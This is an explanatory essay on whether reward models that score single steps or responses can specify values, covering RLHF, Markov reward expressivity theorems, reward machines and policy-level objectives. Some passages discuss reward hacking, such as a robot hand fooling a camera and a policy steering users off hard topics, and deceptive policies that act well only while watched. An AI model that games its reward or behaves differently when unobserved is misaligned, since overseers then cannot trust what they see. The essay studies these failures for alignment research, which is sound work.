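# Whether reward models that score one behaviour at a time can specify values soundly

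## Reward models and what it means to score a behaviour in isolation

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, each act receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to increase the total reward. In a video game, developers can use the game's score as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a rule that scores replies for tact or summaries for fairness, so developers collect judgements of example outputs and fit a function to those judgements. This function, called a reward model, takes in a behaviour and returns a single number.

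Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the central method for adapting large language models into chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three processes: people evaluate a system's outputs, supervised learning fits a reward model that imitates their evaluations, and reinforcement learning moves the system towards outputs that score well. In some versions, another language model judges the outputs.

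A reward model scores one response, or one step of a task. Designers mostly care about how a system behaves overall, across steps and users. Whether individual scores can add up to a correct judgement of overall behaviour depends on how they are produced and how training uses them.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it hard to put consistent numbers on text, so the usual data are comparisons: here are two responses to the same prompt, which is better? To turn such choices into scores, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers borrow a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $r_i$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

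$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a lease, and a half-trained reward model gives 2.0 to response A and 0.5 to response B. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a judge picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, about 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice, so it is 0.20 if the judge picked A and 1.70 if the judge picked B. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss. A vote for B pulls the two scores together about four and a half times as strongly as a vote for A pushes them apart, because the model gave B the lower probability.

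A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. Because judges compare responses to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and the model would fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons alone don't determine whether a good lease summary deserves more reward than a good poem.

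At each token (a word or piece of a word), an outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, given the prompt and all the previous steps.

### From scores to an objective

A system's *policy* gives the probability of each action or response in every situation. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of situations and actions. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards are usually discounted by multiplying a reward $t$ steps after the start by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy produces.

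Suppose a booking assistant acts twice. It first either checks the traveller's calendar (probability 0.8) or skips the check (0.2). After a check, it always books a flight. After skipping, it either books a flight or hands the job to a person, each with probability 0.5. The reward is −1 for checking, 0 for skipping, 10 for booking after a check, −5 for booking without one, and 2 for handing over the job. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

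This policy can produce three trajectories. Check-then-book returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and happens 80% of the time. Skip-then-book returns −4.5 and skip-then-hand-over returns 1.8, and each happens 10% of the time. The expected return is 6.4 − 0.45 + 0.18 = 6.13.

That figure can also be calculated using the policy's *occupancy measure*, which is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes each possible transition. In this example, the situation and the action determine what comes next, so those two are enough to identify a transition.

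| Situation | Action | Occupancy | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Check calendar | 0.80 | −1 | −0.80 |
| Start | Skip check | 0.20 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Checked | Book | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 10 | 7.20 |
| Unchecked | Book | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | −5 | −0.45 |
| Unchecked | Hand over | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |
| **Expected return** | | | | **6.13** |

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the general identity as

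$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} \mathcal{R}(s,a)\,\mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a)$ the occupancy. The formula is linear: each act contributes its frequency times a fixed number. The 10 for booking after a check stays 10 however often the policy does anything else. That is the exact sense in which the objective values behaviours in isolation.

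For chatbots, the trajectory is often just one prompt and one response, so the expected return is the average score of the responses. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. In this one-shot setting, the undetermined constant for each prompt does no harm because the policy can't influence which prompts arrive. In a long conversation, the policy can influence later prompts, so arbitrary differences in score between topics can give it an incentive to steer the conversation toward higher-scoring ones. Casper and colleagues mention that a question-answering model trained this way could similarly gain by nudging people away from difficult subjects.

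In reinforcement learning, a "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it is a moral or ethical principle. Lambert points out that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two. A system can estimate future reward very accurately without serving anyone's moral or ethical principles.

### Four things a score can leave out

A reward model can only respond to its input, so two behaviours that look the same in the input get the same score. Casper and colleagues recount a case in which people judged a simulated robot hand from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because this looked just like reaching for it in the images. A better camera angle would have helped there, but the omissions discussed below are harder to capture in the input.

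Giving a patient a painkiller is good care if the last dose was six hours ago and dangerous if it was twenty minutes ago. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition, gives both acts the same number unless the current state includes the time of the last dose. Recording doses on the patient's chart solves the problem by making that time part of the current state. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that many reward-learning methods implicitly assume a Markov reward because their reward models take a single transition as input.

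Some faults can be seen only by comparing a system's outputs with one another. If a teacher writes thirty letters of recommendation and calls each pupil the best in the class, the letters are worthless as a set, even though any one of them reads well. Casper and colleagues note that some preferences are "inherently distributional", and give gender balance as an example. A story about a surgeon may have a man or a woman as its hero, and neither choice is a fault in that story. But a system that picks a man every time has a fault that can't be found in any single story. A longer transcript would not help, because the fault depends on what the policy does in other conversations.

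Whether a component is good can depend on the other components of the same work. A metric bolt doesn't fit a nut with an inch thread, so an inspector who checks bolts and nuts separately can approve every part of a machine that falls apart. Unlike separate outputs, components end up in one object, which somebody could examine whole. Often the object is too big for that, which is one motive for recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate work they could not judge alone. The same difficulty arises on a small scale when a judge marks one response against a rubric, a list of separate criteria.

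A score for a single behaviour does not capture the reasons behind it. If one shopkeeper gives correct change out of honesty and another does so because an inspector is watching, both transactions get the same score, but the shopkeepers may act differently when the inspector is away. Outcome reward models have a similar gap. As Lambert notes, their training does not capture reasoning errors, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct.

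It is disputed whether the reasons for a behaviour need their own score. In the comments on his post *Reframing inner alignment*, davidad (2022) argues that a deceptive policy which is actually bad must do something bad on some trajectory. A function that evaluated the policy on all trajectories, including rare ones, could then penalise the bad act without any theory of motives. TurnTrout replied that some policies would very probably find inputs on which such a function scores bad behaviour highly. Even if davidad is right about functions that score whole policies, a reward model that scores sampled responses has no access to the trajectory on which the inspector is away.

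### What would make a specification sound

A specification is *sound* if, when learned without error, it ranks policies in the intended order. Subramani and colleagues explain that the whole ranking matters, not only the top policy, because training often fails to reach the best policy, so the signal has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

Skalse and colleagues give an example of a reward function that ranks outcomes wrongly. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic (1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (0), though the owner would rather have the two rooms. Skalse and colleagues call the owner's and designer's reward functions hackable in this case, because some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the designer rewards the attic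 and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. The specification is still not fully sound, since a clean kitchen and a dirty one get the same score.

Both cases can be fixed by setting the scores to 1, 1 and 1. But if the attic and the bedroom share a pile of boxes, the owner may want both rooms cleaned or neither, and separate scores for each room cannot express this. Cleaning neither room scores zero, so for that to beat cleaning only one, each room's score must be negative. Cleaning both then scores lower than cleaning one. More data or a larger network would not help, because the problem is that each room is scored separately. A reward that could also depend on which rooms are already clean could express the wish by giving −1 for cleaning the first room of the pair and +3 for cleaning the second. Whether a score can express a wish therefore depends on what the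 score may take as input.

A reward model can also learn the wrong ranking when it could have represented the right one. Casper and colleagues describe raters who always value an action of type A at 1. The raters recognise an action of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merit in the other 60% and value it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of pairwise comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit places it about 0.4 above B, even though the raters' own values for B average 4. Casper and colleagues also point out that correct labels are not enough, since many reward functions can fit the same data, and strong optimisation then tends to lead to cases where the fitted function departs from what people want.

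Skalse and colleagues prove that even a small difference between two reward functions can make them hackable. If every stochastic policy is a candidate, the pair is always hackable unless both functions rank all policies identically or one ranks all policies as equal. They acknowledge that this is a strict test, since two reward functions fail it if any change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other, whether or not training would find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a result need not count as reward hacking merely because it falls short of the best. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a less strict criterion from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

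davidad draws the line between the two kinds of failure as a pair of questions, whether one is optimising for the right thing and whether one has optimised for it enough. Soundness belongs to the question of the right thing. To ask about it is to imagine the reward model fitted perfectly and the policy trained without accident, and to see whether something is still wrong.

### The reward hypothesis

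The optimistic answer is the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates it to a 2004 proposal by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. If that is right, anything worth wanting can be specified by some reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the hypothesis precisely enough to be true or false. In their version, for any goal there is a reward function and a discounting rule that rank one policy at least as high as another exactly when the goal does. This means that some reward always passes the soundness test, and they prove which conditions a goal must meet for that to hold. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, are more critical, counting the hypothesis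 among the dogmas that have shaped the field. Casper and colleagues also note that RLHF assumes it implicitly, perhaps without justification.

Developers who train a reward model rely on a stronger assumption than Sutton's claim. Bowling and colleagues show that a suitable reward exists almost trivially for any goal that satisfies the standard axioms of rational preference, provided the reward can depend on the agent's entire history. Computing such a reward can require a complete memory of that history, but a chatbot's reward model is usually given only one prompt and one response.

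## What a reward on single steps can and cannot express

A Markov reward depends only on the current step, so it cannot express some tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which ones. In its setup, a designer, Alice, knows exactly what she wants and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. The paper leaves aside the difficulties of learning.

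### Three kinds of task

Alice can state her task in three ways. She can list the acceptable policies and rule out all others. She can rank policies, for instance as excellent, tolerable and dangerous, and leave some pairs unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, which lets her approve any trajectory that reaches the goal safely within thirty steps or a subgoal within twenty. A reward function expresses the task if its returns agree with her list or ranking. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

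Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any single deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. One such reward gives 1 for the action the policy prescribes in each state and 0 for any other action. Markov rewards can fail when someone would accept either of two policies but no policy in between.

Suppose a caretaker walks past a north gate and then a south gate every evening, and at each one either locks it or leaves it open. The owner wants exactly one gate locked and doesn't mind which. A Markov reward assigns four numbers: $N_L$ and $N_O$ for locking the north gate or leaving it open, and $S_L$ and $S_O$ for the south gate. Write $V_{LO}$ for the return of locking north and leaving south open, and so on. Without discounting,

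$$V_{LO}+V_{OL}=(N_L+S_O)+(N_O+S_L)=(N_L+S_L)+(N_O+S_O)=V_{LL}+V_{OO}.$$

If the two acceptable policies are both optimal, the left side is twice the highest possible return. Neither term on the right can exceed that return, so both must equal it, which makes locking both gates and locking neither optimal too. Letting the acceptable policies differ in return doesn't help, because if each of them had a higher return than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right.

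Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this task, "choose each action in exactly one state", and show that no change to the discount factor or to the effects of the actions lets a reward on single steps express it. The opposite task, in which the owner wants the attic and the bedroom either both clean or both untouched, has the same problem. The problem also arises when a designer wants a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction but doesn't care which. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but if the state is only the robot's position, the reward for moving left from one square can't depend on which way the robot moves from the others.

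The result also depends on what Alice requires of the reward. Suppose the owner wants at least one gate locked and regards the three policies that achieve this as equally good. If all three must tie for first place, the equation above implies that the fourth ties with them. If they only have to beat the fourth, a reward of 1 for each locked gate works, giving returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0. However, locking both gates then scores higher than locking one, even though the owner regards them as equally good.

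### Testing whether a reward exists

For a small environment, a computer can determine whether a suitable reward exists. Each policy's expected return is linear in the rewards, so one can write Alice's wishes as linear equations and inequalities with the rewards as unknowns. Abel and colleagues require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and that return to be higher than that of certain other policies by a margin $\epsilon$. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, then finds the rewards that maximise $\epsilon$. These rewards express the task if the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, and otherwise no Markov reward does.

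The comparison policies, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe, are those outside the acceptable set that differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one state. With twenty states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but only 40 differ from any given policy in exactly one state. Comparing against the fringe is enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. The optimal policy is acceptable, so this path must enter the acceptable set, and the last policy before it does is on the fringe. That fringe policy is at least as good as the starting policy, so acceptable policies that beat the whole fringe also beat everything else outside the set.

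The same reasoning gives a check that can be done by hand. A suitable reward can exist only if it is possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, with every policy along the way also acceptable. The caretaker's two acceptable policies differ at both gates, and changing the action at only one gate gives an unacceptable policy, so no such reward exists.

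The search is efficient only because rewards may take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when rewards must come from a fixed, finite set, such as 0 and 1, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time.

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the test on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a randomly chosen transition rule. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the tasks. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and fell strikingly as those policies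 became less alike. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the rest than when they also had to tie with one another.

Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to these environments. A random set of policies is also an odd model of a task, because the policies may have nothing in common. When people want a robot to avoid a fire, the policies they accept all keep it away from the fire. The experiment is good evidence that inexpressible tasks are not limited to contrived cases, but it doesn't show how often a designer would meet one.

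A second experiment used the test to design a reward. A robot on a small grid tries to reach a goal and avoid a fire, and 35% of its moves slip sideways. Abel and colleagues chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, both steer at right angles to the dangerous direction and rely on slips to make progress. With the computed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of the two. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The usual reward fixes a particular tolerance for risk, even though it looks like a neutral statement of the task.

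A reward that works in one environment can also fail in another. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a system should take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2. In one building, action 1 keeps the system in its current room and action 2 moves it to the other. In a second building, these effects are swapped. Rewarding the system for being in room 1 produces the right behaviour only in the first building, and rewarding it for being in room 2 does so only in the second. No reward for being in a room works in both. The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, which here is the room. Rewarding the right action in each room would work in both buildings, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on more than the state.

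### The axioms behind a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues give a complete characterisation of the preferences a Markov reward can express, rather than searching for counterexamples. They start from preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories, without reference to any environment. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary between transitions, can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

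| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are comparable, if only as equally good | Refusing to weigh justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | No cycles of preference | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged | Maximising deliveries under a limit on average complaints |
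| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one | Putting safety first at any odds |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A past step can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it | Locking exactly one gate |

The fifth axiom is the one that separates Markov rewards from rewards in general. Let $u$ be the worth of a history, $t$ a transition, and $A$ and $B$ two possible futures. The axiom amounts to

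$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)],$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. Let $A$ be locking the south gate and $B$ leaving it open. After locking the north gate, the caretaker should prefer $B$. After leaving the north gate open, he should prefer $A$. The difference $u(A)-u(B)$ has only one sign, and multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 can't flip it.

A goal that limits an average can violate independence. Suppose a courier firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible with at most one complaint a day on average. On a careful day it delivers 10 parcels and gets 1 complaint, and on a rushed day it delivers 30 parcels and gets 2 complaints. The firm prefers careful days, since rushed ones break the limit. But if a coin toss each morning closes the depot half the time, the careful plan averages 5 parcels and half a complaint, the rushed plan averages 15 parcels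 and 1 complaint, and both stay within the limit. The firm now prefers the rushed plan, even though the closures affect both plans equally. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show this violation, and another to show that constrained objectives can violate continuity.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study what happens without continuity. They consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. No finite penalty can express this, because a large enough gain would outweigh a small enough chance of the penalty. It takes two numbers, one for safety and one for ordinary reward, with reward used only to break ties in safety. Few people hold such a goal in its strict form, since most accept the small risk of death in driving to the cinema.

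The completeness axiom troubles philosophers more than engineers. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward is committed to all five axioms, and so to ranking a walk on the beach against breakfast, or happiness against justice, on a single scale. They conclude only that designers should know what they lose by using rewards, not that they should stop using them.

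What the independence axiom rules out depends on what counts as a gamble. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. This appears to break the axiom, which implies that a random choice between two equally good actions is exactly as good as either. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the system's own random choices, and entropy bonuses then follow from the axioms.

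Bowling and colleagues also assume away any preference between two policies that differ only in a situation neither ever reaches. Abel, Dabney and their co-authors count such a preference as a task that reward cannot express, but Bowling and colleagues treat the two policies as equally good because they produce the same histories. That assumption is unjustified for a designer who cares what a system would have done if the situation had arisen.

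### Several objectives, risk and what could have happened

The axioms are hard to apply to practical goals, so Skalse and Abate directly examine which goals in three familiar classes a Markov reward can express. They define a task as a complete ordering of policies, including policies that choose actions at random.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule ranks policies in the same way as some fixed weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose an assistant can help one of two users each day. Helping the first gives the users benefits of (4, 0), helping the second gives (0, 4), and tossing a coin to choose gives (2, 2) on average. If the aim is to make the smaller average as large as possible, tossing the coin is best. Under a weighted sum, its value is exactly halfway between those of the other two policies, so it can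 never beat both. Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward also cannot express strict priorities, counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another.

A single reward fails to express strict priorities only when the comparison includes random policies. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in safety between them. A large enough weight on safety makes that difference outweigh any gain in the second objective. A designer who knows the environment and cares only about deterministic policies can therefore express the priority with one reward, though the required weight may be very large.

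A Markov reward also cannot express some kinds of risk aversion. Many people would take 5 for certain over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution as maximising the expected value of a concave function of the total, such as its square root. The expected square root is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ for the certain option and $\sqrt{11}/2 \approx 1.66$ for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Taking the square root preserves the ranking but changes the returns in a different way, so no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of another's. The value of the next unit depends on how many units the system already has, and a Markov reward doesn't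 include that information.

There is an exception when the environment branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state. Because the state then identifies the history, a second reward can transform the return in any way the designer likes.

Their third class is modal tasks, which concern what a system could do, such as "Always be able to return to the start." A robot can satisfy this task without ever going back. Walking through a door is harmless in a house where it opens from both sides, but violates the task in a house where it locks behind the robot. A reward on situations and actions gives that step the same number in both houses. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can match a modal task in any one environment, but that no ordinary reward matches it in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what the system could do.

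That theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so its importance depends on the practical argument that accompanies it. To write the reward for a new house, the designer would have to list every place from which the robot can still get back. Reinforcement learning is attractive largely because it works in environments that nobody has mapped in such detail.

### Putting the history into the state

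The standard reply to these results is to enlarge the state, which works for the caretaker. If the state at the south gate includes what he did at the north gate, we can reward him as follows.

| State | Lock | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| North gate | 0 | 0 |
| South gate, north gate locked | 0 | 1 |
| South gate, north gate open | 1 | 0 |

Every evening with exactly one locked gate now returns 1, and every other evening returns 0. The reward is still Markov and still attaches to one step, but it now scores the combination of the two choices when the second is made, instead of giving locking the south gate a value of its own. Bowling and colleagues cite follow-up work that resolves the two-state task with a similar construction.

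A caretaker who picks a gate at random each evening also scores well under the new reward. An owner who wants the same gate locked every night must add last night's choice to the state as well. The grid robot's state must include its previous direction of travel, which roughly quadruples the number of states.

With memory, rewards on single steps can also express the square root of a total. The state includes the running total, and each step's reward is the increase in that total's square root. Going from 0 to 4 then gives a reward of 2, going from 4 to 9 gives 1, and the rewards add up to the square root of the final total. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that includes such a running total, or "stock", in the decision problem, which allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

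The number of states needed depends on how much history the goal requires. Suppose exactly one of ten gates should stay open. If the state records every earlier choice, there are 1,023 states, and each extra gate roughly doubles the number. If it records only which gate is next and whether none, one or more than one is open so far, 27 states are enough. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on unrestricted histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of cases grows very quickly as histories get longer.

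A *reward machine* is a small automaton that records only the history the reward depends on. It runs alongside the environment, changes state when certain events occur, and determines the reward from its state and the current step. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an office robot that must complete three sub-tasks in a fixed order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The machine only has to record how many sub-tasks the robot has completed. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), this memory makes a history-dependent reward Markov, so standard learning algorithms apply. Classical reward machines can't represent noisy rewards, and the paper extends them to do so. People who rate the same behaviour often disagree, so anyone fitting a reward machine to human ratings would probably need that extension.

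Enlarging the state also changes the rater's question from "should he lock this gate?" to "should he lock this gate, given what he did at the other nine?" A rater who reads the full record has to work out which parts matter, and the reward model needs examples of many more cases. If the rater reads a summary instead, the score depends on whoever chose its contents. When the summary omits a relevant event, two evenings that deserve different scores look identical and get the same score, which is the problem the larger state was meant to solve.

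A chatbot's reward model already has some of this memory if it takes the prompt and the complete response as input. It can then give a lower score when the second paragraph contradicts the first. It can't account for anything outside that input, such as what the chatbot told the same user last week.

Giving the reward unlimited memory fixes only violations of the fifth axiom. The courier firm's limit applies to an average over all the days that might happen, which no record of past days contains. Expected return is linear in the probabilities of different histories, whether or not the reward has memory. A goal that depends on those probabilities nonlinearly therefore needs an objective defined on the whole policy, of the kind included in Subramani and colleagues' comparison of seventeen formalisms.

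### Whether a single number is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. This is a claim about where abilities come from, and it could be true even if no reward function could express some goals. But they also claim that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. They regard maximising such a reward as the general problem, and learning with several objectives as a special case.

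Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this gets the relation backwards, since a single number is a vector with one entry. They are right mathematically, and Skalse and Abate's theorems confirm that several rewards with a suitable rule can express goals that one Markov reward can't. Bowling and colleagues agree that vectors express more, but add that the extra goals violate at least one of the axioms. That counts against vectors only if goals have to satisfy the axioms, and the courier firm's limit on complaints is an ordinary business rule that violates the independence axiom.

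Vamplew and colleagues also make the practical argument that a system that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its users' priorities change, while a system that has only received the total has to learn again. They also argue from biology that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, so they doubt that one signal could carry both. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argues that the open-ended process of evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from the one the reward hypothesis describes. How animals work is weak evidence about what a designer can specify, since a designer can build a system that works differently.

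*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) replaces the reward with a margin that compares one situation and action with another, and defines the best policy by its average margin against every other policy. Margins can form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, which is impossible when each option has a single score. But they still compare single steps, so they don't help with the caretaker's gates.

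Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum of scores can miss good compromises. Suppose a clinic scores patient leaflets for accuracy and clarity. One leaflet scores (10, 0), another (0, 10) and a third (4, 4). With any weights that add up to 1, the third leaflet scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. Scoring each leaflet by the lower of its two marks would put the third first, and that score is still a single number. In this case the clinic does better to apply that rule to each leaflet than to its average marks. If it printed the first two leaflets in equal numbers, the averages would be (5, 5), which beats (4, 4), although half the patients couldn't understand their leaflet and the other half would get false information.

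## Values that belong to many outputs together

A reward model that reads a complete response can judge everything in it, so the limits of single-step rewards matter much less for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. But it still can't check values that apply to many responses together, because no single response can violate them. If a thousand people ask for a story about a surgeon, the heroes shouldn't all be men, and if they ask for a coin flip, about half of them should get heads.

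### Why one best response is always enough

Suppose a prompt has a finite number of possible responses. The policy gives response $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and the reward model gives it the score $r(y)$. The expected score is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y).$$

The expected score is a weighted average of the individual scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring response is therefore optimal. If several responses tie for the highest score, every mixture of them is also optimal, and the scores provide no basis for training towards one mixture rather than another. Scoring whole conversations doesn't change this, because $y$ can stand for a conversation as well as a response.

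Take the request "flip a fair coin". Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers heads, and let $r_H$ and $r_T$ be the scores for heads and tails. The expected score is

$$J(p)=r_T+p\,(r_H-r_T),$$

which is a straight line in $p$. If heads scores higher, the best policy always answers heads, and if tails scores higher, the best policy always answers tails. If the scores are equal, every policy is optimal, including the one that always answers heads. No pair of scores makes 50/50 the only optimum.

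Many other values also depend on the probabilities in a non-linear way.

| Value | What it asks of the policy | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Varied answers to the same request | The chance that two draws differ, $1-\sum_y \pi(y)^2$ |
| Calibrated sampling | Frequencies that match a target $q$ | The distance $\tfrac12\sum_x \lvert \pi(x)-q(x)\rvert$ |
| Consistency | The same choice when the options change places | $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the chances of picking a given option in each order |
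| Fairness across users | Equal approval rates for two groups | The gap $\lvert p_1-p_2\rvert$ |
| A quota | A woman as hero in at least 30% of stories | 1 if $p\ge 0.3$, otherwise 0 |

Unlike the coin example, consistency does not require a policy to be random. If one option is known to be correct, rewarding correct choices also produces consistency. The difficulty arises when either choice is acceptable as long as the policy sticks to it. This is the caretaker's problem with the two gates, except that the two choices now occur in separate conversations, so a record of the current conversation cannot link them.

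### What the penalty for leaving the base model does

The usual penalty for drifting away from the base model, the one that developers started with, isn't linear in the probabilities. If its strength is $b$ and the base model gives response $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}.$$

*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of this formula with an added term for diversity.

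Suppose the base model answers heads 80% of the time when asked to flip a coin, so the odds of heads are 4 to 1. Training multiplies those odds by $e^{(r_H-r_T)/b}$. If a rater scores heads and tails equally, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the trained model keeps the base model's bias. To get 50/50, tails must score higher than heads by $b\ln 4$, or about $1.39b$.

That gap measures the base model's bias, not how much anyone values tails. For a second base model that answers heads 60% of the time, the right gap is $b\ln 1.5$, or about $0.41b$. With the first model's gap, it would answer heads only 27% of the time. A small $b$ also makes the odds more sensitive to errors in the gap. An error of 0.05 changes the odds by a factor of 1.6 when $b$ is 0.1, and by a factor of about 150 when $b$ is 0.01.

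Developers could instead penalise distance from a uniform distribution, which is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus. Equal scores then give exactly 50/50, but the preference for a fair coin comes entirely from the penalty, not the reward model. The same bonus also pushes the policy towards random answers when someone asks for the capital of France, and a coin that should land heads 70% of the time still needs an artificial gap of $b\ln(7/3)$ between the scores for heads and tails.

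### Objectives defined on the whole policy

Other kinds of objective can express these values. Subramani and colleagues compare seventeen formalisms for stating objectives. For every ordered pair, they determine whether the first formalism can express every ranking of policies that the second can in every finite environment.

It matters whether a designer applies a non-linear function before or after averaging. To express caution about risky totals, the designer would apply the function to each trajectory's return and then average. To express a quota, the designer would average first and then apply the function to the result.

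Suppose a designer wants a certain trajectory to occur at least half the time and doesn't care how far its probability exceeds that. A function applied to the average over trajectories can express this objective by giving 1 when the probability is 0.5 or more and 0 otherwise. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function that scores each trajectory separately can express it. In the simplest case, a policy produces the desired trajectory with probability $p$ and one other trajectory the rest of the time, so the expected value of any such function has the form $a+cp$. Policies with $p=0.6$ and $p=0.9$ both meet the target, so they must have the same expected value, which forces $c$ to be zero. But then a policy with $p=0.1$ also has that value, even though it misses the target. A judge who scores conversations one at a time therefore can't express the quota, even with a perfect transcript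 of every conversation.

More general formalisms can express values that belong to many outputs together. A designer may use any function of the occupancy measure, which Subramani and colleagues prove is exactly as expressive as using any function of the policy's distribution over trajectories. Combining several expected returns with an arbitrary function is equally expressive, provided the designer may use as many reward functions as there are possible transitions. In an environment with twenty states and three actions, that could mean 1,200 reward functions. Even these formalisms can't distinguish two policies that differ only in situations neither ever reaches. Only a direct ranking of policies can express every ranking, and it does so by definition.

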